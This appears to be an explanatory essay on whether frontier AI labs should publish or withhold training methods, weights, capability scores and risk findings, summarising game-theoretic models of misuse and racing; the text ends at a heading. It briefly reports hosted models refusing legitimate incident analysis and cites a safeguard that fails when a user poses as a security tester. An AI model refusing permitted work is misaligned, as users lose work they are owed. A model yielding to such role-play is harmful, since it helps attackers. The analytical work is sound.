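# Secrecy or Disclosure of Frontier AI Training Methods: Which Better Serves Safety

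## What laboratories can keep secret, and why it might matter for safety

Frontier AI laboratories are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Training such a model takes a great deal of computing power and know-how. The know-how, called the training method, includes how to design the network, how to choose and clean the data, and what order and settings to use in training. Laboratories published much of this in scientific papers in the 2010s, but now they keep much of it secret, including some methods that make models safer.

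Researchers disagree about whether secrecy helps safety. If a method lets its user build a model that can plan a cyberattack or help design a pathogen, keeping it secret may reduce the number of such models. But many of the people who study how models go wrong, and who check what companies claim about them, have only public information to work from. Much depends on what exactly a laboratory withholds, and people arguing about "openness" often conflate several kinds of disclosure.

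### Four things a laboratory can disclose

Besides the training method, a laboratory has the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who has them can run the model without repeating the training. The laboratory also knows its model's capability levels, or how well it does at tasks such as writing software. It also has risk findings, meaning what its staff or outside testers have learned about how the model misbehaves, how people could misuse it and whether the safeguards hold.

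Suppose a laboratory's new model is good at finding security flaws in software. The laboratory could publish the training recipe but keep the weights secret, and a rival with enough chips could then build something similar. It could put the weights online without explaining how it trained the model. Anyone with the hardware could then run the model right away, though few would know how to build its successor. It could announce only that the model found 90 of the 100 flaws planted in a test, and rivals would learn what is possible but not how to achieve it. Or it could report only that the model, which normally refuses to attack live systems, stops refusing when a user poses as a security tester. That warning would reveal almost nothing about training, but it would help customers who rely on the safeguard and, until someone fixes it, attackers.

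Laboratories have differed in which parts of their work they release. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced the language model GPT-2, came with a technical paper on the method, test scores and a list of likely misuses, but OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes pages of exam results and a long account of risks, but omits the model's size, the hardware and how OpenAI put the dataset together. Meta released Llama 4 in 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download the weights, but according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, it issued no technical report.

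The categories overlap. Running downloaded weights requires knowing the network's architecture, so a company that releases weights also reveals the architecture, though not the data or the recipe. Risk findings are even harder to separate from methods. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the laboratories, cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

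### From open papers to closed recipes

OpenAI is the clearest example of a laboratory becoming more secretive. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. By 2018, its charter said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing and make sharing safety research more important. It first tested this approach in earnest with GPT-2, which it released in stages, starting with a version 8% of the full size, according to MIT Technology Review. It released the full weights in November 2019. With GPT-4, in March 2023, it withheld the training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. Other companies have also become less open. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers yearly on what they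 disclose, the average fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year, although new questions and newly added companies may account for some of the drop. Companies tended to disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks, but training data and computing power were among the most opaque subjects. By 2026, there was also a dispute over disclosing risk findings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed within days. In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish because they feared exposing trade secrets.

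Safety was not OpenAI's main motive for secrecy in 2023, by its own account. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong about open-sourcing AI, because at some point it would be easy to do great harm with such models. But according to *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name* (Mollman, 2023), he also conceded that safety was "not yet as salient a reason" as competition. A month later, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he granted that openness keeps power from concentrating among those who build AI, but still thought it irresponsible to open-source the very powerful models to come. These arguments are mostly about releasing models that people can run, so one could accept all of them and still want OpenAI to publish GPT-4's size or the make-up of its training data.

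### Patent, trade secret or publication

A company with a new method can patent it, keep it as a trade secret or give it away.

A patent gives an inventor a temporary exclusive right to an invention in exchange for publishing it. According to the US patent office's *Trade Secret Policy* page, the inventor must supply a "detailed and enabling disclosure", one good enough for a skilled reader to carry out the invention, and in return may exclude others from practising it. Patents generally last for up to 20 years, and the patent office generally publishes an application 18 months after filing, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* on trade secrets from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for this field. In many countries, that is before the examiners have decided. If the application then fails, the company has disclosed its method without gaining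 an exclusive right to it.

A trade secret involves no public disclosure. WIPO's *Guide to Trade Secrets and Innovation* lists three tests that the great majority of countries apply: people in the business do not generally know the information, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, such as using confidentiality agreements and restricting access. Protection needs no registration, starts immediately and has no fixed end. A secret combination of publicly known elements can qualify, and so can "negative" information, the record of what a company tried and found useless. A fair amount of a laboratory's know-how about AI training is probably of one kind or the other.

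Trade secret law protects only against dishonest ways of obtaining a secret, such as spying or breaching a confidentiality agreement. A rival who works out the same method independently may use, publish or even patent it. A rival may also buy the product and take it apart to see how it works (reverse engineering), although in some countries a sales contract can forbid this. Employees who leave must keep the secrets but may use the general skill and experience they gained, and it is hard to separate the two. Protection ends once the method is generally known in the field.

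Reverse engineering normally limits how long a secret lasts. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, explain that trade secret law assumes rivals will catch up in a time roughly matched to what the invention cost. They argue that this often fails for decision-making software, such as programs that score loan or job applicants, because a single organisation may run it where no competitor can examine it. A frontier model is a middle case. Customers never see the training method, but they do see the model's outputs, and a rival can train its own model on those outputs, a process called distillation, to acquire some of the abilities without learning the method.

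In the 2010s, laboratories mostly published their methods freely. When a company does this, everyone can learn the method on the day the paper appears, and the company gives up any exclusive claim to it. But publishing protects the company in a way that secrecy does not, because a published method counts as prior art, the existing knowledge against which examiners judge whether a patent application is new. A rival should therefore not be able to patent the method later and stop the company from using it.

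A patent is much closer to publication than to secrecy in its effect on proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors. It may stop a competitor from selling a service built with the method in a country where the patent holds, but it will not stop a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service from reading the application. Secrecy also appeals to companies for other reasons, since they train models on their own machines, out of sight, and a method may be outdated before any patent office grants a patent on it.

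Laboratories can also share a method without publishing it. Information remains a trade secret when its holder shares it under a confidentiality agreement, so a laboratory can show a method to an auditor, a government or another company's safety team. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to give further technical details to third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. Cofone and Strandburg argue more generally that disclosure has several audiences, who want different information for different purposes, and that treating it as all-or-nothing leads to worse choices. They also warn against leaving the choice to the company, since it can use a trade secrecy claim to hide bad design as easily as to protect an investment.

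### What publishing a method changes

When a laboratory publishes a method it had kept secret, more people can do safety work on models built that way and check the laboratory's claims. The GPT-4 report contains a small example of how secrecy limits such checks. OpenAI found that portions of BIG-bench, a public collection of test tasks, had been included in GPT-4's training data by accident, and it left that benchmark out of its results. A model that has seen a test in training may score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure, and this applies to safety tests too. OpenAI looked for the overlap and reported it, but outsiders could not search the data themselves.

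Publication also lets more developers, some of them careless or hostile, build capable models. How much difference it makes depends on whether others would soon have rediscovered the method, stolen it, or reached much the same capability by distillation or from a rival's release. In 2019 OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped that withholding the model would limit who did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling replicated GPT-2 in August 2019, only six months after the announcement, and that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model. This is better evidence about withholding weights than about withholding methods, because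 OpenAI's technical paper was public all along. GPT-2 was also tiny by later standards, and few groups could afford to repeat a frontier training run today even if they knew the method.

The effect of disclosure on racing is the least certain. A leader that publishes its methods gives up some of its lead, so it has less room to delay a release for more testing. Laggards who can copy the leader may feel less need to cut corners, or they may see a chance of winning and spend more. According to the standard argument for trade secrets, which Cofone and Strandburg set out and partly dispute, companies will also invest less in new technology if competitors can use it for free. Economists usually count that as a drawback of disclosure, but it could be a benefit when the new technology is a more dangerous model. However, disclosure also tends to speed up follow-on innovation, the later inventions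 that build on a published one, and these would include dangerous inventions as well as useful ones.

### Why the kind of method matters

How much each of these effects matters depends on the method. A capability method mainly makes models more able or cheaper to train. Publishing one carries the full risk of proliferation but benefits safety only indirectly, by helping outsiders understand current models better and experiment on similar ones. Capability methods are also hard to confine. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that the innovations behind GPT-2 were so central to basic AI research that controlling work on them would mean slowing AI progress as a whole. Readers will disagree about whether that is a reason to publish or to stop.

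The case for secrecy is weaker for safety techniques, which are methods meant to make models better behaved, harder to misuse or easier to check. If a technique is published, developers who would never have invented it may still adopt it, and the public is better off if even the least careful company has it. Some details may still be worth keeping secret. For example, knowing exactly how a filter blocks requests for weapons information would help someone get past it. But a company whose customers pay for reliable behaviour also has a commercial reason to keep its techniques from rivals, and it could present that reason as a concern for safety.

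Decisions about disclosure are harder for dual-use methods, which improve both capability and safety, because publishing them advances both. The GPT-4 report describes one such method. OpenAI predicted the finished model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, from small training runs with the formula *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *C* is the computing power used in training, *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the small runs, and *c* is the error that no amount of computing power removes. It could also forecast some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI argued that knowing roughly what a model will be able to do before training it leads to better decisions about safety. The same predictability saves money, because extensive trial and error is too expensive on a run of that size. OpenAI published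 the formula and a graph of the fit, but the graph showed computing power only relative to GPT-4's, and the report left out the engineering that made training so predictable. Readers learned that such forecasts work, but a rival that wanted the savings still had to work out how to make its own training predictable.

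## Models of who gains when a method is published

Publishing a method can help both people who want to cause harm and people who want to prevent it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, listed the factors that decide which side gains more. They considered only whether publication raises or lowers deliberate misuse, and left out its benefits for science, the economy and public oversight, so research that raises misuse might still be worth publishing.

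### Attackers, defenders and the fix

Publication makes little difference to attackers who would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from other attackers. Researchers often also defend publishing by saying that some other group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard that argument, since every group could use it. They suggest that researchers instead ask what they would want the whole field to decide.

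To gain from published research, attackers must also find it, understand it, and learn enough from it to act. Some publications supply everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a lot of money and further knowledge. Even research meant for defence, such as the details of a safety filter, can help attackers.

Publishing a method helps some attackers much more than others. A group with world-class researchers might have invented the method itself, and a group with no expertise cannot apply it. Attackers between these extremes gain the most, and Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of capability the "Goldilocks zone". Its width depends on the research. The zone includes even very able attackers if only a handful of scientists could have had the idea, and it includes amateurs if the release contains a program that anyone can run.

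Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it, but they also need a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many more people would look for one after publication, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to get it to everyone at risk. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building. Publishing a centrifuge design for enriching uranium is worse, since it helps a state make a bomb without helping anyone build a better shelter.

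### Why software disclosure is a poor guide

Both sides in the dispute over GPT-2 drew comparisons with computer security. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using the security field's term for warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two Brown University students who rebuilt the model, objected that software researchers often wait only about a month, while OpenAI waited several months.

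*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a coordinator, acting in the public interest, who decides how long to keep a software flaw secret, and a vendor who decides when to release a patch. If the coordinator publishes immediately, attackers can use the flaw before a patch exists. If it never publishes, the vendor has little reason to hurry, because much of the damage falls on its customers, and attackers may find the flaw in the meantime. The best deadline is long enough for the vendor to write a patch but short enough to make it act. The industry settled on 90 days, with a possible extension of 30.

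*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI is weakening the conditions this arrangement depends on. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, vendors must patch it before attackers rediscover it, and users must install the patch before attackers can work backwards from it to a working attack, called an exploit. AI agents can now find the same flaws cheaply and independently, and the time it takes to turn a patch into an exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

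Shevlane and Dafoe accepted that disclosure often works for software, but argued that people often use AI to exploit social habits, which nobody can patch. In one case, criminals used generated speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, and they would lose a lot by giving that up. Detection may not help much either. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help others detect such text. When the team discarded the articles that its detector caught, the detector did worse on the rest until they retrained it. Screening telephone calls for fake voices would also require surveillance and produce false alarms.

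They also pointed out that the defenders are often large technology companies, which could have made the discovery themselves and so learn less from publication than attackers do. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

Their main examples were forged text and speech. The case for publication should be stronger when the danger is a model that finds software flaws, because software can be patched. But AI does not always repair software as well as it attacks it. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the same flaws to exploit and to repair. In five software environments with non-public tasks, repair scores were higher than attack scores in two and lower in three. On 209 publicly known memory errors,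 an agent running GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks but only 178 repairs, although an agent with the older GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly better at repair. After a defending agent had stopped the original exploit, a different exploit still worked in 92 of 524 tests, about 18%. Some of those tests caught repairs that were still in progress, so finished patches may hold up better.

### Whom withholding delays

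Shevlane and Dafoe's framework does not show how to weigh one factor against another. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) does so with a mathematical model of a laboratory deciding whether to release the weights of a model it has already trained.

The model has two main groups, sophisticated adversaries and defenders. The adversaries include state agencies and organised criminal groups. The defenders are the many maintainers and organisations that protect software and other systems, often with few resources. If the laboratory withholds the weights, both groups look for a substitute, such as a stolen copy, a distilled model or a rival's release. The acquisition rate, which measures how quickly a group succeeds, is λ_S for sophisticated adversaries and λ_D for defenders. When there are several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up.

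Commey assumes that each rate stays constant, so that a group still searching after two years is as likely to succeed in the next month as one that has just started. The probability of having a substitute by time *t* is then 1 − e^(−λ*t*), and the average wait is 1/λ. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of withholding:

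- Adversaries with a substitute: 1 − e^(−0.95) ≈ 61%
- Defenders with a substitute: 1 − e^(−0.70) ≈ 50%

Releasing the weights would have given them to everyone. After one year, withholding them keeps the capability from 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders, so release would help defence more than attack if the model is equally useful to both.

The same result holds over the long run. Suppose that access counts for less the later it comes, at a discount rate ρ. An actor that finds a substitute at time *T* has it from then on, which is worth e^(−ρ*T*)/ρ today. With a constant acquisition rate, the average of e^(−ρ*T*) is λ/(λ + ρ), so a group's expected access under withholding is

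*A* = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

Discounted access always rises with λ, so withholding a method gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, withholding gives adversaries about 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90, a small advantage for adversaries. Both would get 2.86 after an immediate release.

The baseline rates are illustrative assumptions. Researchers have measured how long rival developers take to match a leading model, which is different from how long a particular criminal group takes to get one it can use. The formula also treats the two groups' searches as independent. When a rival laboratory puts comparable weights online, both groups get them on the same day, so the more that substitutes come from public releases, the smaller the difference between the groups.

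Commey argues that rivals' releases make withholding less effective, but Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to disregard that argument. Commey's position makes sense for a single laboratory, which cannot stop its rivals from publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe's makes sense for a government or industry body that sets a rule for all laboratories, because the rule would change what the rivals do.

Restrictions sometimes hold back defenders. In July 2026, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself. But the safeguards on hosted models caused this problem, and a substitute was already available.

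### What can reverse the result

More access does not necessarily mean more harm. Commey describes several ways withholding can still be the better policy, even if adversaries find substitutes faster.

The capability may be more useful for attack than for defense. If its usefulness to a group is *q*, release adds *q*e^(−λ*t*) to that group's expected capability at time *t*. Commey's baseline sets *q* at 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. After a year, release still adds slightly more to defenders, 0.47 against 0.43. But during about the first seven months it adds more to adversaries, because few actors on either side have found a substitute and the difference in usefulness matters more. With the same numbers, a policymaker worried about the next few months could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one planning for the next few years.

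Defenders may also be the faster group. If the rates are 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, and the method is equally useful to both, release adds 0.82 to adversaries after a year and only 0.22 to defenders.

Opportunistic attackers would misuse a model if it were easy to get but would not go to much trouble to find one. Their acquisition rate is close to zero, so release gives them nearly the full benefit. Suppose the model is equally useful to everyone, and a unit of capability does as much good with defenders as it does harm with sophisticated adversaries. At the baseline rates, release then gives defenders 0.50 units and sophisticated adversaries 0.39 after one year, a net gain of 0.11. Opportunists gain nearly a full unit, so their misuse cancels that net gain if each unit does about 11% as much harm with them as with sophisticated adversaries.

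Release may also cause losses that nobody can undo, because a laboratory can cut off a user of its own service but cannot recall weights that people have copied. Commey represents this as a one-time loss. In the model, the advantage of release over control always grows as adversaries get faster at finding substitutes, and in many cases release becomes the better policy once they are fast enough. But if opportunistic misuse or irreversible loss is large enough, control is better however fast the adversaries are. If the benefits of wide access are large enough, release is better even when adversaries are slow.

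### Four ways to release a model

Commey then compared four policies by computer on a measure of welfare that subtracts expected harm and irreversible loss from the benefits of access. The comparison covered one baseline case and 2,048 other combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Who gets the model | Welfare in the baseline case | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | Everyone at once, with safeguards that experts can remove | −1.112 | 43.6% |
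| Defender-first window | Selected defenders, then everyone | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | Users whom the laboratory admits and can monitor | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Everyone at once, with few safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Removable safeguards do well because they still deter opportunists. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. The speed of adversaries made less difference, with controlled access best in 25.3% of combinations when they were slowest and 12.9% when they were fastest.

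The percentages depend heavily on the range of assumptions, so they are not the odds that a policy is right. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. That share also fell from 31.5% when the assumed benefits of wider access were at the low end to 6.5% when they were at the high end. Those benefits include outsiders' ability to audit the model, which is the closest Commey's analysis comes to counting independent safety research. Commey combines it with privacy, competition and several other benefits in a single assumed number.

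The defender-first window was narrowly the best option in the baseline case, and Landolt and colleagues give a stronger argument for it. In their model, attackers race to exploit software flaws while defenders race to patch them, and a laboratory chooses how long defenders have its new model to themselves. Defenders have more to do because they must test a patch before shipping it. With the success rates assumed for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker takes about seven weeks on average to find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender takes about ten to find it and ship a patch. Users then take about nine more weeks to install it. Attackers keep their advantage whether both sides get the model at once or neither gets it. In the main calculation, a 24-week head start for defenders reduced the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Anthropic's Project Glasswing similarly gave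 selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, which Mozilla reportedly used to fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the public release.

There are two reasons for caution about this result. The success rates came from a panel of five experts simulated by a language model. And attackers in this model stay one generation behind until the public release, while those in Commey's can find a substitute at any time. In Commey's version, a window of length τ gives selected defenders a real head start with probability

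μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which they put protection in place. At the baseline rates, with μ at 2.5 a year, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders are slower (μ = 0.5) and adversaries faster (λ_S = 4), it succeeds only 11% of the time, and a longer window would hardly help.

### From weights to methods

Commey's results are about weights, which people with the right hardware can use almost immediately. The hardware requirement can itself be hard to meet. Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory behind the open-weight model Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. Someone who has only a training method must also collect the data, pay for a training run and find people who can manage it.

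In an extension, Commey adds a delay between release and effective use that can differ between groups. Suppose a laboratory publishes a method instead of weights, with the baseline rates and equal usefulness unchanged. The adversary, a state agency with plenty of chips, needs six months to train a model with the method, and small defenders can never afford to. After one year, publication has added 0.39 to the adversary's expected capability and nothing to the defenders'. If the defender is instead a large AI company and the adversary is a criminal group without chips, publication adds 0.50 to defence and nothing to attack. When a method is published, having the compute and skill to use it can therefore matter more than finding substitutes faster.

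Opportunistic misuse is one of the strongest arguments against releasing weights, but it applies much less to methods, because someone who will not go to the trouble of finding a substitute is not going to run a large training job. Small defenders also benefit less from methods, since they would have to do the same training. Shevlane and Dafoe made a similar distinction in 2020. They expected a scientific insight to help highly capable groups that could not quite have found it themselves, code to help less capable groups, and weights to help those who could not afford the training. They also warned that a publication often leads to further work that makes it easier to apply. For example, a well-funded reader might use a published method to train a model and then put the weights online, where opportunists could use them.

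In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) identify two effects of training becoming cheaper for everyone. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer gets more performance for the same money (the performance effect). The largest developers therefore tend to stay ahead and discover new dangerous capabilities first, while smaller ones reach them later. The leaders can use the time in between to prepare defences, although this may not work in fields such as biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence. Publishing a capability method shortens that time for rivals who could not have found the method themselves, and could also change how hard they race.

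Large developers may also gain more from a method because some methods save a greater proportion of computing power at larger scales. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared older and newer ways of training language models at several sizes. Most of the improvements they tested saved a modest share of computing power, which was about the same at every size. But the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had a larger advantage over the earlier LSTM design as computing power increased. They estimate that the improvements they studied make training about 20 times as efficient for a very small run of 10^16 operations, but about 3,360 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10^22, the scale of large models in 2023. If the gains from future methods also grow with scale, publishing one would help a well-funded company or state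 far more than a university group or a criminal gang.

The larger estimate is extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the study covers only pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage. Methods for later stages may spread more easily, because a developer can apply them to an open-weight model that someone else has paid to train. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past methods favoured large training runs, but suggests this may be because developers were building ever larger models and looked for methods that suited them. Developers short of chips have a reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, and publishing one would give small groups access to more capability, whether they are attackers or defenders.

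## Models of racing developers: does visibility slow the race?

Disclosure can also change how fast laboratories work and how careful they are. Researchers have studied this with models of a race in which each developer gains from being ahead, but everyone loses if something goes badly wrong. These models mostly concern capability visibility, which means that others know how capable a developer's AI systems are but not how it trained them. In an early model, visibility makes the race more dangerous. In two models from 2026, it can help developers hold back, though not in every case.

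### When knowing a rival's position raises the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e*, the enmity, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than lowering safety does.

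Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by going below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team. Losing to the leader is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is at most Δ/*e*. With an enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.6 if its lead is 0.3, but only 0.2 if its lead is 0.1.

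Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Conditions | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters more, high enmity (μ = 2, *e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Cutting corners matters more, lower enmity (μ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, but it is hard to arrange. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues could argue that AI researchers were close to it, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Laboratories now test their own models constantly, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns, and which of those is safer depends on the conditions. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the big risks, so the danger is high only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public,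 the danger is high whenever the top two teams are close. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement.

### Different disclosures, different effects

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), judged each kind of disclosure separately. Publishing science and source code worried him most, because it removes many of the differences between developers and leaves more of them close to the lead. Suppose part of the control mechanism for a very powerful AI can be built only after the rest of the AI is finished, and takes six months. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and still be first, but one with a month's lead could do it only by letting a less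 careful rival overtake it. The same problem arises if a safe version of the AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good, provided it did not reveal too much else. Outsiders might contribute more to safety than to capability, because a developer gets plenty of objective feedback on what its AI can do but can more easily fool itself about whether the AI is safe. He thought openness about capabilities would help governments and the public prepare but might intensify the race. He generally favoured openness about goals and governance, because a developer that expects to share in a rival's success has less reason to rush.

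Bostrom also considered publishing early and stopping later. Methods released long before the dangerous stage would probably have spread by then anyway, so publishing them does little harm. But a laboratory that can stop publishing whenever it likes has not made a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and Bostrom saw such a promise as one of the main attractions of openness.

### A race in which both firms can stop

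In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and decide when to stop. Each firm advances its technology at a steady speed until it stops for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Pushing the frontier forward also risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. This risk disappears once both firms have stopped, and they can keep earning money from what they have already built.

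To decide whether to continue, a firm compares two rates. If another month of development would raise all its later profits by 3% and carries a 2% risk of disaster, it continues. If the risk is 4%, it would rather stop, as long as its rival stops too. In symbols, with profit π and disaster risk λ, the firm continues while

∂ log π / ∂(own technology) > λ.

If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, a firm that stops when the two rates become equal knows that its rival will notice, make the same comparison and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that neither firm goes past this point in any equilibrium, meaning any pair of strategies in which neither firm would gain by changing only its own.

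If news of a stop travels slowly, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival carries on, and the risk of disaster continues. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain. If detection is fast enough, every equilibrium ends in a stop. The firms overshoot the stopping point by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay, because each would prefer the other to stop first.

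Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects its rival of being a type that will never stop. The outcome depends on how much they trust each other:

- **Low trust:** neither firm stops in any equilibrium, so disaster is certain.
- **Medium trust:** there are two kinds of equilibrium. In one, firms willing to stop do so immediately. In the other, nobody stops.
- **High trust:** it can pay to stop first, even without knowing that the rival will do the same. Two willing firms may still race forever, but the maximum probability of this falls quickly as trust rises. If the odds that a rival is willing are twice the minimum for this zone, the probability is at most a quarter.

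### Why faster detection can make things worse

The firms can stop together on a date they both expect, or one can stop first and the other follow when it finds out. Faster detection makes stopping in sequence easier but undermines a joint stop, because a firm then loses less by breaking the plan, waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and only then stopping itself.

The formulas in *Racing to Ruin* make it possible to compare the choices. In the paper's main example, taking the unit of time as a year, racing carries about a 63% chance of disaster a year. Suppose each firm puts the odds that its rival is willing to stop at only 9 to 100, a chance of about 8.3%. Each choice then has the following value, in years of current profit:

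| Average time to detect a stop | Stop on the expected date | Wait for proof that the rival stopped on that date | Stop first, while the rival races until it hears | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a delay of 3.3 years, stopping on the expected date is better than waiting for proof, so the plan holds. With a delay of one year, waiting is better, so both firms wait and neither sees the other stop. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so the race continues until the disaster. With a delay of six months, stopping first is better than racing. In this example, the planned stop fails if the average delay is below about 2.3 years, and an early stop becomes possible again below about seven months.

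A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm where a large one would help. With these parameters, this reversal occurs only when each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster detection never rules out an early stop. The percentages are low because a successful joint stop is worth ten years of current profit, far more than racing. Other parameters would change them.

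### Hidden progress inside a laboratory

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that, like real laboratories, can slow down without stopping and speed up again later. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and disaster is possible only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing together no faster than safety knowledge does.

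Whether the firms race or pace depends on the risk. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5. Both firms do better pacing together than racing together if the risk is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), or 0.5. Below that, they cannot sustain pacing. Between 0.5 and (1 − *g*)α, which is 1, both would prefer to pace, but a firm whose rival keeps racing does better to race too. Above 1, a firm gains by slowing down at least briefly, even if its rival keeps racing.

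Now suppose that rivals see a model only when the firm deploys it, after a lag *L*. A firm can secretly speed up during the lag and gain a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival finds out, and it keeps that lead if the rival responds by racing. At intermediate risk, the firms can therefore sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the same profit rates and the paper's discount rate of 3, the formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time if the risk is constant at 0.9 whenever the frontier is ahead of safety knowledge. If the risk is 0.6, the maximum is only 0.09, because the firms have less to lose from a race and a smaller secret lead is enough to tempt them.

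When the risk is very low or high enough, the length of the lag does not affect whether pacing is possible. The firms in this model also know the true risk. Laboratories that underestimate it could race even if they could see each other perfectly, so publishing risk findings might slow them more than publishing capability scores would.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag with an "embedded evaluator", an outside organisation that tracks research inside the laboratory before a model's release. Their example is METR, which evaluates AI models. An evaluator could report how capable an internal model is without telling rivals how to build it.

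### Why the models disagree

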